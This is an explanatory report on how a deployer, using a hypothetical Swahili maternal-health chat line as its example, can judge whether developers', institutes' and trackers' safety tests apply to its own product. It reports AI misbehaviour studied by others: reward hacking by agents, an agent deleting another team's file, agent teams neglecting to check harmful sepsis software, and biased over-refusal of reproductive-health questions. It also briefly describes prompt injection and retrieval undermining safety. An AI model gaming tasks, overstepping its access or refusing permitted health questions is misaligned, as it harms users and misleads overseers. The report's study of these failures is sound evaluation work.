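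Companies have given this explanation before. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that after an earlier election test, Meta and Google staff said they expected the chatbot versions to best reflect their work on voting information. Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach its own chatbot first, and it hoped to improve the API's controls later. The hypothetical health service should therefore ask whether each safeguard in a system card runs on the API by default, has to be switched on, or exists only in the developer's own app.

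With an open-weight model, the deployer also has to consider which company runs it. Li and colleagues examined 29 providers in late 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Prices were mostly close to the official ones, but speed, maximum text length and error handling varied more. A shorter limit could affect safety if the host drops the start of a long conversation without warning, since a woman may have mentioned her high blood pressure there. Li and colleagues did not compare the safety or quality of the answers, so their study provides no evidence that one host's copy refuses fewer requests than another's. They also belong to the team behind AI Ping, the service that collected the data, so they have an interest in showing that hosts differ.

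Some software chooses a host separately for each request. In one calculation, this cut the cost of using Qwen3-32B by 37.8% compared with buying directly from the official provider. That saving would appeal to a deployer with little money, but two users who sent the same message could get answers from differently configured copies of the model, and a test on one host would not cover the others.

### Retrieved documents and teams of agents

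The software firm could have the chat line search the ministry's leaflets and paste relevant passages into the prompt before the model answers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it may well make answers more accurate. However, *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared eleven models with and without retrieval and found that retrieval can make a model less safe, even when both the model and the documents are safe. A leaflet that warns about overdoses, for example, might supply a dose to someone who wants to harm herself. The paper also found that existing methods of provoking unsafe answers work less well on systems with retrieval, so a developer's usual attacks could miss failures there. The language of the documents can matter too, as the earlier test with foreign web pages showed.

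Some products divide a task among several agents. On a chat line, one might sort messages by urgency, another search the leaflets and a third write the reply. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team behaves as safely as a single copy of the same model. A lone agent, or a manager agent with eight programmer agents, had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No software could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which alone would cost $108,000, more than the $100,000 budget for all 100 patients.

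With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A deployer therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or from a team's results on a different task.

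Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, and less likely to fix harm when they noticed it. Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24 points more cases than teams. The difference shrank to four points once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it. The model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's final result, which could have made the link look stronger, although it had to support every label with a quotation. Diffusion of responsibility explained the news recommender results less well.

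Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the work. The study covers only Claude models writing software under two incompatible goals, so its figures do not apply to a chat line. The hypothetical health service could still ask which agent, if any, checks the whole reply before a woman receives it.

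### Questions for the supplier

A supplier that answers "we use Llama" has told the health service almost nothing. The IT officer could send these questions to the software firm and ask for written answers:

1. Which model and dated version does the product use, and where did the firm get it?
2. Has anyone compressed it? If so, to how many bits and by what method, and who tested the compressed version's refusals?
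3. Has anyone trained it further? If so, on what data, and how did its Swahili refusals change?
4. Which company runs the model, and can requests go to another host when that one is busy or expensive?
5. What does the system prompt contain, and who can change it?
6. Which filters check messages and replies, and does the chat line still send a reply if a filter stops working?
7. Which documents and tools can the model use, and who keeps the documents up to date?
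8. How many agents work on a reply, and which of them is responsible for the whole?
9. How much notice will the service get before any of this changes, and who will repeat the tests?

Without answers to the first three questions, the service cannot match the product to any published result. If the firm rents the model from another company, it may not know all the answers and should pass on the questions it can't answer.

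### Confirming that the served model is the tested one

For an open-weight model on the firm's own server, the simplest check is to compare checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file. If the developer publishes the original file's checksum and the firm's copy has the same one, the parameters are almost certainly identical. Compressing the file changes its checksum, so a firm using a compressed version needs a published checksum for that version. The check doesn't cover the system prompt or filters, or confirm that the server runs that file.

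A firm that uses an API can request a dated version of the model instead of always getting the newest one. If the host honours the request, planned updates won't take effect unnoticed. The provider will eventually retire the dated version, and the service will then need new tests.

A deployer can also compare the hosted model's answers with those of a trusted copy. Li and colleagues cite a method called Model Equality Testing, which tests statistically whether two sets of answers come from the same model. In a simple version, the firm sends the same prompts many times to both and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. It then pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and measures the difference again, repeating this thousands of times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits differ as much as the original sets, the host is probably serving something other than the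 trusted model.

Such a test needs enough answers. If the firm compares only refusal rates, the number it needs from each side is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of noticing a real difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The firm would need about 200 answers from each side to notice a fall in refusals from 90% to 80%, and a script could collect them in an afternoon. It would need about 2,300 from each side to notice a rise in dangerous advice from 1% to 2%, and someone with medical knowledge would have to judge them.

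A harmless change in settings can alter the answers, so a difference does not prove that the host's version is less safe. A match covers only the prompts and times tested, so a host that switches to a weaker model under heavy load could still pass a test run when demand is low. The firm also needs a trusted copy for comparison. For an open-weight model, it could rent a larger server for a day and run the original. For a closed model such as Fable 5.1, nobody outside Anthropic has the original, so the hypothetical health service could only save answers from its own trial and repeat the same prompts every week. That might reveal a large change after launch, but the service would still have to trust Anthropic that the version it started with was the one described in the system card.

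## Checking who will use the system

A model can answer medical test questions almost perfectly and still be little help to the people who consult it. Most test questions are complete and clearly written, but a real user may leave out the symptom that matters, spell words as they sound, misunderstand a correct reply, or live somewhere that makes the advice impossible to follow. Even if the hypothetical health service could confirm that its chat line runs exactly the model the developer tested, it would not know how well the chat line would help the women who use it.

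### Where the information gets lost

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured this gap directly. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Three groups used chatbots based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

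When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and named a relevant condition significantly more often.

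Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models' responses included a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, partly because users had given too little information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that users began 16 of them with only part of the necessary information and added symptoms later in just seven of those. Users then named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models' responses had included one.

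Users also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those in users' final answers. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident", while others ignored correct advice. A warning to trust the chatbot less would therefore not have solved the problem.

Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice users got. Two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care, which was correct.

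The participants were not in pain or afraid, and the models date from 2024, so a deployer should not apply the 34.5% figure to a current model. Bean and colleagues think newer models would score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether real users would benefit. A developer that reports only the model's own score does not show whether they would.

### Tests that imitate patients

Developers could simulate users by having one model play the patient and another give the advice. Bean and colleagues tried this with the same ten scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results did not predict in which scenarios real people would struggle to identify a condition, and only weakly predicted where they would choose the wrong action. Exam questions were no better at predicting how real people would do. In several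 cases, a model scored over 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

Patients seldom begin with a well-formed question. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap" and points out that doctors close it by taking a history. In an older study it cites, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. If a woman wrote only "my head hurts" to the hypothetical chat line, the model would need to ask about her vision, swelling and stage of pregnancy before advising her. A test that supplies these details in the first message cannot show whether the model would ask for them.

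The form of a test can also distort its result. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, which recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave that study's 60 cases to six models in four formats, keeping the medical information the same. The format affected the models' answers, although the paper rejects the simple conclusion that natural conversation fixes the problem. The 51.6% figure is therefore a reason to worry that a chat line might miss emergencies, but it is not an estimate of how many it would miss.

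### Spelling, script and dialect

*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on messages much like those the hypothetical chat line would receive. Users had sent the 3,153 WhatsApp messages to a maternal-health organisation in India, in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. Many users typed their language in Latin letters instead of its own script, including 83% of those who wrote in Hindi. The models labelled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to judge, and the researchers compared these labels with people's labels. For some combinations of model and language, the overall score was up to 24 points lower for messages in Latin letters.

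The average results for the four best models show which mistakes increased:

| Correct label → model's label | English | Own script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency → emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency → non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency → too vague | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency → non-emergency | 77.3% | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-emergency → emergency | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
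| Non-emergency → too vague | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly two million extra errors at this one organisation. But the models recognised emergencies almost equally often in both scripts, and most of the extra errors involved women without an emergency. More seriously, the models failed to flag about a third of emergencies in every script, including those in English.

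The harm from a "too vague" label depends on what the product does next. If it passed all messages with that label to a midwife, about 85% of emergencies in Latin letters would be flagged or reach the midwife, compared with 79% of those in the language's own script. The midwife would also receive a quarter of the ordinary messages in Latin letters. If the product replied only "please give more details", some women might give up.

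Swahili normally uses Latin letters, so this gap would not affect the hypothetical chat line. Informal spelling and mixed Swahili and English could still cause problems that a developer's tests may not reveal. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that most safety evaluations contain no mixed-language text. It also cites research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. If filters misread a dialect of English, the language for which they have the most training data, they could also misread a rural Swahili dialect.

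### Education and background

A model may also answer the same question differently depending on who appears to be asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They put a short biography of the user before each question, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country, and compared the answers with those given without a biography.

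On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers. The largest drop was for users in both groups. Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. The other two models refused no more often than usual. Claude declined to discuss female health and reproductive anatomy, among other topics, with some less educated foreign users, although it answered the same questions for others.

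These models are old, and few people introduce themselves with a biography. The researchers also had a model write many of the biographies, which may have exaggerated the stereotypes, and they tested only English. So the results cannot show how a current model would treat a woman who writes simple Swahili, but they are a reason for the hypothetical health service to compare answers to the same question written in an educated and an uneducated style.

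A user with little schooling may also find it harder to act on a correct answer. *CARE-Bench* describes a reply to "I feel dizzy" that contains relevant medical information but does not make clear what to do now. A grader might reward such a reply for being thorough, even though a frightened woman reading it on a small screen might miss the sentence that tells her to go to hospital.

### The Nairobi clinics

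Some of the best evidence that a language model can help in a poorer health system comes from Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red signals interrupt the clinician, who decides what to do.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics, where Penda had randomly given half the clinicians access to the tool. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about six fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about seven fewer per 100 visits). Among patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared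 with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and the reviewing doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error.

The randomised trial that followed, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), did not show a larger benefit to patients. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Clinicians with the tool did write better notes and treatment plans.

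The clinicians were an important safeguard. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert and judged the tool's advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2% of them. A clinician could reject such advice, but a woman using a chat line might follow it. Clinicians also had to recognise good advice. Michigan Public (2026), a US radio station, reported that a clinical officer in Nairobi credited the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. The trial was too small to measure such rare benefits, or equally rare harms.

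Penda already had electronic records and a strong programme for improving care, and it also put a great deal of work into the tool. Its staff added Kenyan guidelines, local disease patterns and the clinics' own procedures to the prompt, and changed the alerts so that the tool would not ask for tests the clinics lacked. They then coached clinicians and tracked how often each one left a red alert unresolved. In the first month, before most of this coaching, the measured reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, which could be due to chance. A deployer that copied only the software could not expect the later result.

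The gap is even wider for the hypothetical chat line, because patients at Penda never used the tool themselves. The trial excluded routine antenatal visits and patients who needed immediate emergency care. Only 1.5% of the patients analysed were over 55, so the trial provides little evidence about older people. In one safety report from the earlier study, the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative to a medicine that women should not take in early pregnancy.

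*Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (2026) describes a closer match, a phone-based service in India. It answers high-risk messages with replies that experts wrote in advance, and a model answers the rest using approved guidelines. In a test of 150 labelled messages, the system recognised 86.7% of emergencies. The team also used a model to grade answers to 781 real questions against criteria that clinicians had helped to write. These tests assess only the system's output, so they cannot show whether women understood the replies or reached a clinic. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) notes that a maternal-health assistant's sound answers to fixed questions are weak evidence of how it will work in daily use.

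### Local meaning

Some failures are visible only to people with local knowledge. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes how over 350 people in nine Asian countries looked for such failures in late 2024. IMDA, the Singapore government agency that ran the exercise, first asked experts from each country which biases mattered most there. The Indian experts added caste, and the South Korean experts added physical appearance. Participants then asked four models everyday questions in English and their own languages, without trying to trick the models as an attacker would.

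IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* reports 1,335 biased answers from a half-day session, 86.1% of them after a single message. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, were especially effective. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the biased answers, but this is not the rate at which models failed in those languages, and IMDA notes that participants' language skills influenced the figure. The exercise is better evidence of which biases an English test would miss than of how often users would encounter them. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the next edition, which looked for data leaks. These would matter more to women who share a phone with relatives.

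Medical benchmarks also have local assumptions. *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) criticises HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which Anthropic reports scores in its system card, for basing its scoring on doctors' opinions instead of the strongest clinical evidence. This could turn regional habits into rules. The paper also finds that HealthBench neglects tropical diseases. Adan and colleagues point out that the critique was made without running any models, so it cannot show how much a model's score would change on a test designed for African care.

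Later evidence partly answers the first objection. *Position* (2026) checked 1,135 scoring criteria in HealthBench Professional, the version for clinical work, and found that authoritative guidelines supported at least 86% of the clinical ones. But a criterion can follow a good guideline and still be wrong for a district that lacks the required drug or scanner. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025), which compared HealthBench with Japanese care, warns that a scoring rule might require a US or Russian hotline number for a user with suicidal thoughts. A model that gave the correct Japanese number could lose marks.

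### When help is hours away

A woman with mild cramps early in pregnancy might ask for advice, and the model might tell her to rest and call an ambulance if she starts to bleed heavily. That may be reasonable in a city with a reliable ambulance service, but in a village four hours from a hospital, with no transport at night, she might not get there in time. Safer advice there might be to visit a clinic during the day, or at least to arrange a driver before going to bed. The words and the medical facts are the same in both places, so a grader who did not know where she lived could not tell whether the answer was safe.

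Models sometimes recommend help that is not available to the user. In one of the British conversations that Bean and colleagues examined, the model gave part of a US phone number and then recommended Australia's emergency number. A user in the UK probably knows the right number, but in a district without an ambulance service, even the correct national number could be as useless as a wrong one.

Sending every worried woman to hospital is not a solution either. Suppose the hypothetical chat line receives 1,000 messages, of which 20 describe emergencies. At the average rates that Khullar and colleagues found for messages in a language's own script, the model would flag 13 of the 20 and wrongly tell about 37 other women that they had an emergency. At the rates for messages in Latin letters, it would still flag 13, but the number of false alarms would rise to about 73. For a woman in a city, a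 needless trip might take an afternoon and cost a bus fare. For one who lives hours from a clinic, it could cost several days' income, and she might ignore the next warning.

A single accuracy score doesn't show the balance between missed emergencies and false alarms. The service would need a separate rate for each, and its midwives would have to judge how many needless journeys are worth making to catch one emergency. They might judge this differently from the doctors who wrote the developer's test.

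### Comparing the chat line with existing care

A health official might object that this standard is too high, because many of these women now have nobody to ask. Agweyu and colleagues cite about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. A chat line that caught 13 emergencies out of 20 would be poor by the standards of a good hospital but could still save lives where women would otherwise get no advice.

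This is a fair argument, and refusing every imperfect service would also do harm. But its strength depends on what the women would do without the service. In the British study, people using chatbots did no better than a control group that had search engines and good health websites. Women in a remote district may have much less, so the result could be different there. The Penda study compared clinicians with and without the tool, which is a different question.

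Whether the chat line helps depends on what women would do without it, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 60 of 100 women with danger signs would reach a clinic in time if they all used the chat line. Without it, suppose 70 would ask nobody and 30 would phone a midwife, and 20% of the first group and 90% of the second would reach a clinic in time. That makes 41 women, so the chat line would help 19 more. But if 70 would phone a midwife and 30 would ask nobody, 69 would reach a clinic in time without the chat line, nine more than with it.

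The comparison should also include cheaper improvements. Before Penda used language models, it added reminders based on simple decision trees to its records system. Together with other work on quality, these raised compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. A district might benefit more from a printed list of danger signs and a second midwife answering the phone at night than from a chatbot. Better advice to go to a clinic will also achieve less if the care there is poor. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system.

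To show that the chat line beats existing care, researchers would have to compare two similar groups of women, one with the chat line and one without. They would have to follow both groups in the same way, including women who never sent a message, because counting only satisfied users would miss those who gave up or came to harm. Because deaths and hospital admissions are rare, detecting a fall from 0.4% to 0.3% would take about 55,000 women in each group, by the formula used earlier to compare two hosts. Agweyu and colleagues report that their trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events.

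A more realistic measure is whether women with danger signs reach a clinic in time. Detecting a rise from 41% to 60% would take about 105 such women in each group, or more if the researchers assigned whole villages instead of individuals. The hard part would be finding these women in the group without the chat line. They would have no messages to search, so community health workers might have to visit them.

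No developer could learn from its own tests what these women do now. The hypothetical health service could start finding out before it chose a model, by having midwives ask women at antenatal visits what they did the last time they were worried at night, whom they asked and how long it took to get help.

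## Using tests run by institutes, auditors and public trackers

A deployer that cannot test a model may be able to use results from national AI institutes, nonprofits and specialist companies, which publish tests of many leading models, often for free. Before relying on a test, the deployer should check whether it covered the same model version, the users' language and the harm that matters in the deployment. The deployer should also ask who paid for the test and who could have stopped its publication, because customers rarely hear about results that a developer had the power to withhold.

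These questions rule out much of what is available. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers 18 languages, none of them native to sub-Saharan Africa. Other results don't name the product. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues complained in *HELM Safety* (2024) that the UK's national institute had published results for five models without naming them. A deployer cannot use such results to choose a model.

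### Who controls the institutes' tests

The joint tests by national institutes come closest to what the hypothetical health service needs, because they include Swahili. Adan and colleagues studied who controlled these tests. They distinguished design authority (deciding what to test, what counts as harm and how to score it) from infrastructure authority (controlling the computing power, data, funding and access to models). They applied this distinction to public records of twelve African evaluation projects and of three joint exercises that the institutes held between November 2024 and July 2025.

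| Role across the three exercises | Institutes |
|---|---|
| Led an exercise, or part of one, and ran models | Singapore and the UK (all three exercises); the US and Japan (one each) |
| Ran models but never led | Australia (two exercises); France, South Korea and the EU AI Office (one each) |
| No record of running models | Canada and Kenya |

In the ten-language test, Singapore ran the models in every language on its own platform and wrote the reviewers' guide for judging the answers. Kenyan staff judged the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In the exercise on AI agents five months later, Singapore also ran the ten new tasks Kenya had contributed and scored them with its own instruments. The Kenyans were credited as co-authors, but the records show no right for them to rerun the tests. Canada's position was similar, so national income cannot fully explain this arrangement.

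This division of work may affect how much a deployer can trust the Swahili scores. In the agent exercise, automatic graders disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the grading model. In most risk categories, they disagreed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The people best able to notice the mistakes had little influence over the graders. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this caused the mistakes, but a deployer has good reason to prefer Swahili results that Swahili speakers have checked.

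Only two of the twelve African projects had what Adan and colleagues call high independence, meaning that the team could choose, run and publish its tests, limited only by its resources. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of grant-funded computing to study speech recognition. A group at South African universities collected and labelled tweets in five languages with its own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Both teams controlled the design and infrastructure, but neither tested whether a commercial chatbot is safe.

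Teams that controlled only the design of their tests were at most partly independent. One such team built Uhura, a test of science knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages, and ran it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team published its results independently, but the companies could have withdrawn access at any time.

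Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this finding is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Their sample is also small and covers only projects with enough public documentation. Kenya may have run a model even if a report doesn't mention it, or it may have agreed to specialise in other work. Adan and colleagues plan to conduct interviews, which could settle this.

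Whether testing continues may matter more to a deployer than exactly how independent it is. All twelve projects ran on time-limited resources, and none of the providers' access programmes renewed automatically. The hypothetical health service might find a good Swahili result for this year's model and no result for its replacement. It could still ask an institute's Swahili reviewers how they decided which answers were unsafe, and its midwives could use that advice when they read trial answers.

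### What an auditor could see

An outside tester who can only send prompts to a model cannot tell whether the developer ran a test ten times and published the best result, but an auditor with access to the company's records might. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, would have independent experts verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information. Depending on the audit, they might examine the model's internals, the training process and the company's use of computing power, read records of its decisions, and interview staff. Anthropic's contractor conversations went without bioweapon filters for eleven months, a lapse that a customer could not have noticed but an auditor might have.

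Outside testers usually get much less than this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that one developer brought in several outside groups before a release, including the American and British government institutes. The longest continuous access any of them had was between two and three weeks. Testers could use the developer's API with its ordinary filters on or with safety filters disabled. This helps show whether the safeguards resist attack, but an auditor would also want to know what the company did with the results.

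The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which the proposal describes as the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and consider risks across the whole company. The proposal recommends the first level for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Deployers reading an audit opinion today therefore have to accept that a determined developer could have misled the auditors.

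Suppose auditors issued a second-level opinion on the developer of the model that the hypothetical chat line uses. They might confirm that the developer had tested the version it sells, kept its filters running and reported its failures honestly. They might also check the model's health scores, since the proposal covers harm from unintended behaviour and gives false medical information as an example. But because they would be auditing the developer, they would not see the software firm's system prompt or leaflets, and would have no reason to check whether the model understands a village expression for blurred vision. The service would have more reason to trust the developer's English results, but it would still have no new evidence about its own users.

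An auditor's opinion can also go out of date within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or people start using it differently. Under the proposal, auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding and treat the finding as void once an important assumption fails. A small deployer might have trouble tracking whether a finding still holds, because the public could receive only a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full version.

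Auditors who depend on fees from developers have a reason to be lenient. The proposal calls for disclosure of auditors' financial ties, a waiting period for staff moving between auditors and developers, and a separate body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of its contributors work for organisations that already assess AI models or certify products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the practical obstacles well, but their employers might benefit if audits became common.

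A district health service cannot make a developer accept an audit, but a health ministry that buys for a whole country has more power to do so. The proposal recommends that governments require audits in their purchasing rules, especially for health and defence.

### Public indexes and trackers

Public rankings are free and cover new models quickly. Three appeared in the first three days of December 2026, and they measure quite different things.

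Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that covers 56 models and combines four public tests with one of the company's own. The index measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. The score gives more weight to refusing harmful requests.

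A combined score can hide a difference that matters to a deployer. For example, in an average that counted refusals of harmful requests double, a model that refused 97% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 91.3, and so would a model that managed 90% and 94%. The first would refuse 20% of harmless requests and the second 6%. The operator of the hypothetical chat line expects few malicious users and many questions about bleeding and sex, so it would probably do better with the second model and should look at the two rates separately.

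The index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns, including self-harm, child abuse, weapons and hacking. It leaves out subjects such as bias and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. Even the part on self-harm is of limited use to the health service, because a model can score highly by refusing to help someone hurt herself, yet miss a frightened woman's hints that she might do so.

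Artificial Analysis also distinguishes requests that the model itself refused from those that the provider's interface blocked. This matters when a deployer chooses a host, because another host may run the model without the safeguard that blocked those requests.

This distinction matters more because of how the company runs its tests. It tests proprietary models through their developers' own interfaces, with whatever safeguards those include, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without filters. This reasonably imitates what a determined attacker would encounter, but it is less fair as a comparison between products, since a careful software firm could add a filter to an open-weight model.

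Language is a more basic limit for the chat line. FORTRESS and OR-Bench, two of the public tests behind the index, originally consisted of English prompts. The service should treat the overall score as evidence about how the model handles English unless it finds a separate result for Swahili.

Nvidia and Microsoft, which both build models, helped develop the list of risks behind the index, and two dozen other organisations supported the work. Artificial Analysis chose the index's first harms partly on advice from such partners. A maternal-health service would probably have chosen different harms, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

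The second ranking comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of 17 tests and 78 reports on individual models by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking and testing AI. One of the tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats at a task instead of completing it properly. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the two worst models on this test were proprietary: Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, an article on the news site iAfrica, misleadingly reported on 2 December that open models fared worst. A deployer that avoided open-weight models because of this report could have chosen a model that cheats more often.

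How the models rank also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, but they cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. Some of the differences are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan has not run every test on every model. Its comparison of chemical-weapons safeguards covers 54 models, while its comparison on reward hacking covers only 20.

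RobotCorp, the fictional robot maker, would find the reward-hacking results more useful than the health service would. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A coding agent with access to robot software could do similar damage, whereas the chat line's model would only write replies.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents a deployer from judging whether the questions resemble its own work. Faisal reports that the company pays for its public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models did best on reward hacking. There is no sign that these ties influenced the results, and Gray Swan publishes the data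 behind its charts, but a deployer would want confirmation from a tester with no such ties.

The third ranking comes from Arena, a company that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena took 735 harmful requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to agents built on 15 open-weight models. On average, the agents helped in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small and 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash, so the ranking could help a deployer that has settled on an open-weight model decide which one to use.

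Arena also counted how many requests succeeded at least once in five attempts. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash, 68.3% did. The figure would have been about 95% if every request had the same 44.2% chance of succeeding on each attempt, so the chance of success varies by request. The model never helped with nearly a third of the requests in five attempts, and it helped with the rest in about 65% of runs on average. A deployer would need to know which requests are in each group, which the average does not show. Across the 15 models, fraud requests succeeded more often than hacking requests (18.9% versus 11.6%).

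In 29.5% of cases in the ranking, the agent refused only after taking some action, so a tester should also watch what an agent does, as well as what it writes. Arena tested the agents offline, with no person to press them further, and used another model to grade the results. It has not yet covered proprietary models.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a panel of reviewers to grade companies on their safety practices. A deployer might use the grades to judge which developer is more likely to answer its questions honestly. But a company's grade can't replace test results for a particular model, because the same company may sell a large model and a cheap one that behave very differently.

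### How medicines agencies rely on one another

Small medicines regulators have a similar problem. They have too few assessors to repeat the review of every new drug, so they use the work of a larger agency or of the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO guidance from 2021 calls this "reliance". The smaller agency gives significant weight to another body's assessment but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it. Under one WHO procedure, participating agencies receive the full assessment and inspection reports in confidence and aim to decide within 90 days.

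The arrangement depends on conditions that AI deployers mostly lack. The smaller agency must confirm that the medicine on its market is essentially the one the larger agency assessed, with the same ingredients, strength and manufacturing process, and the manufacturer must report later changes. A company that hosts a language model, however, can compress it, change its filters or replace it without a customer noticing, and the available checks on a proprietary model are weak.

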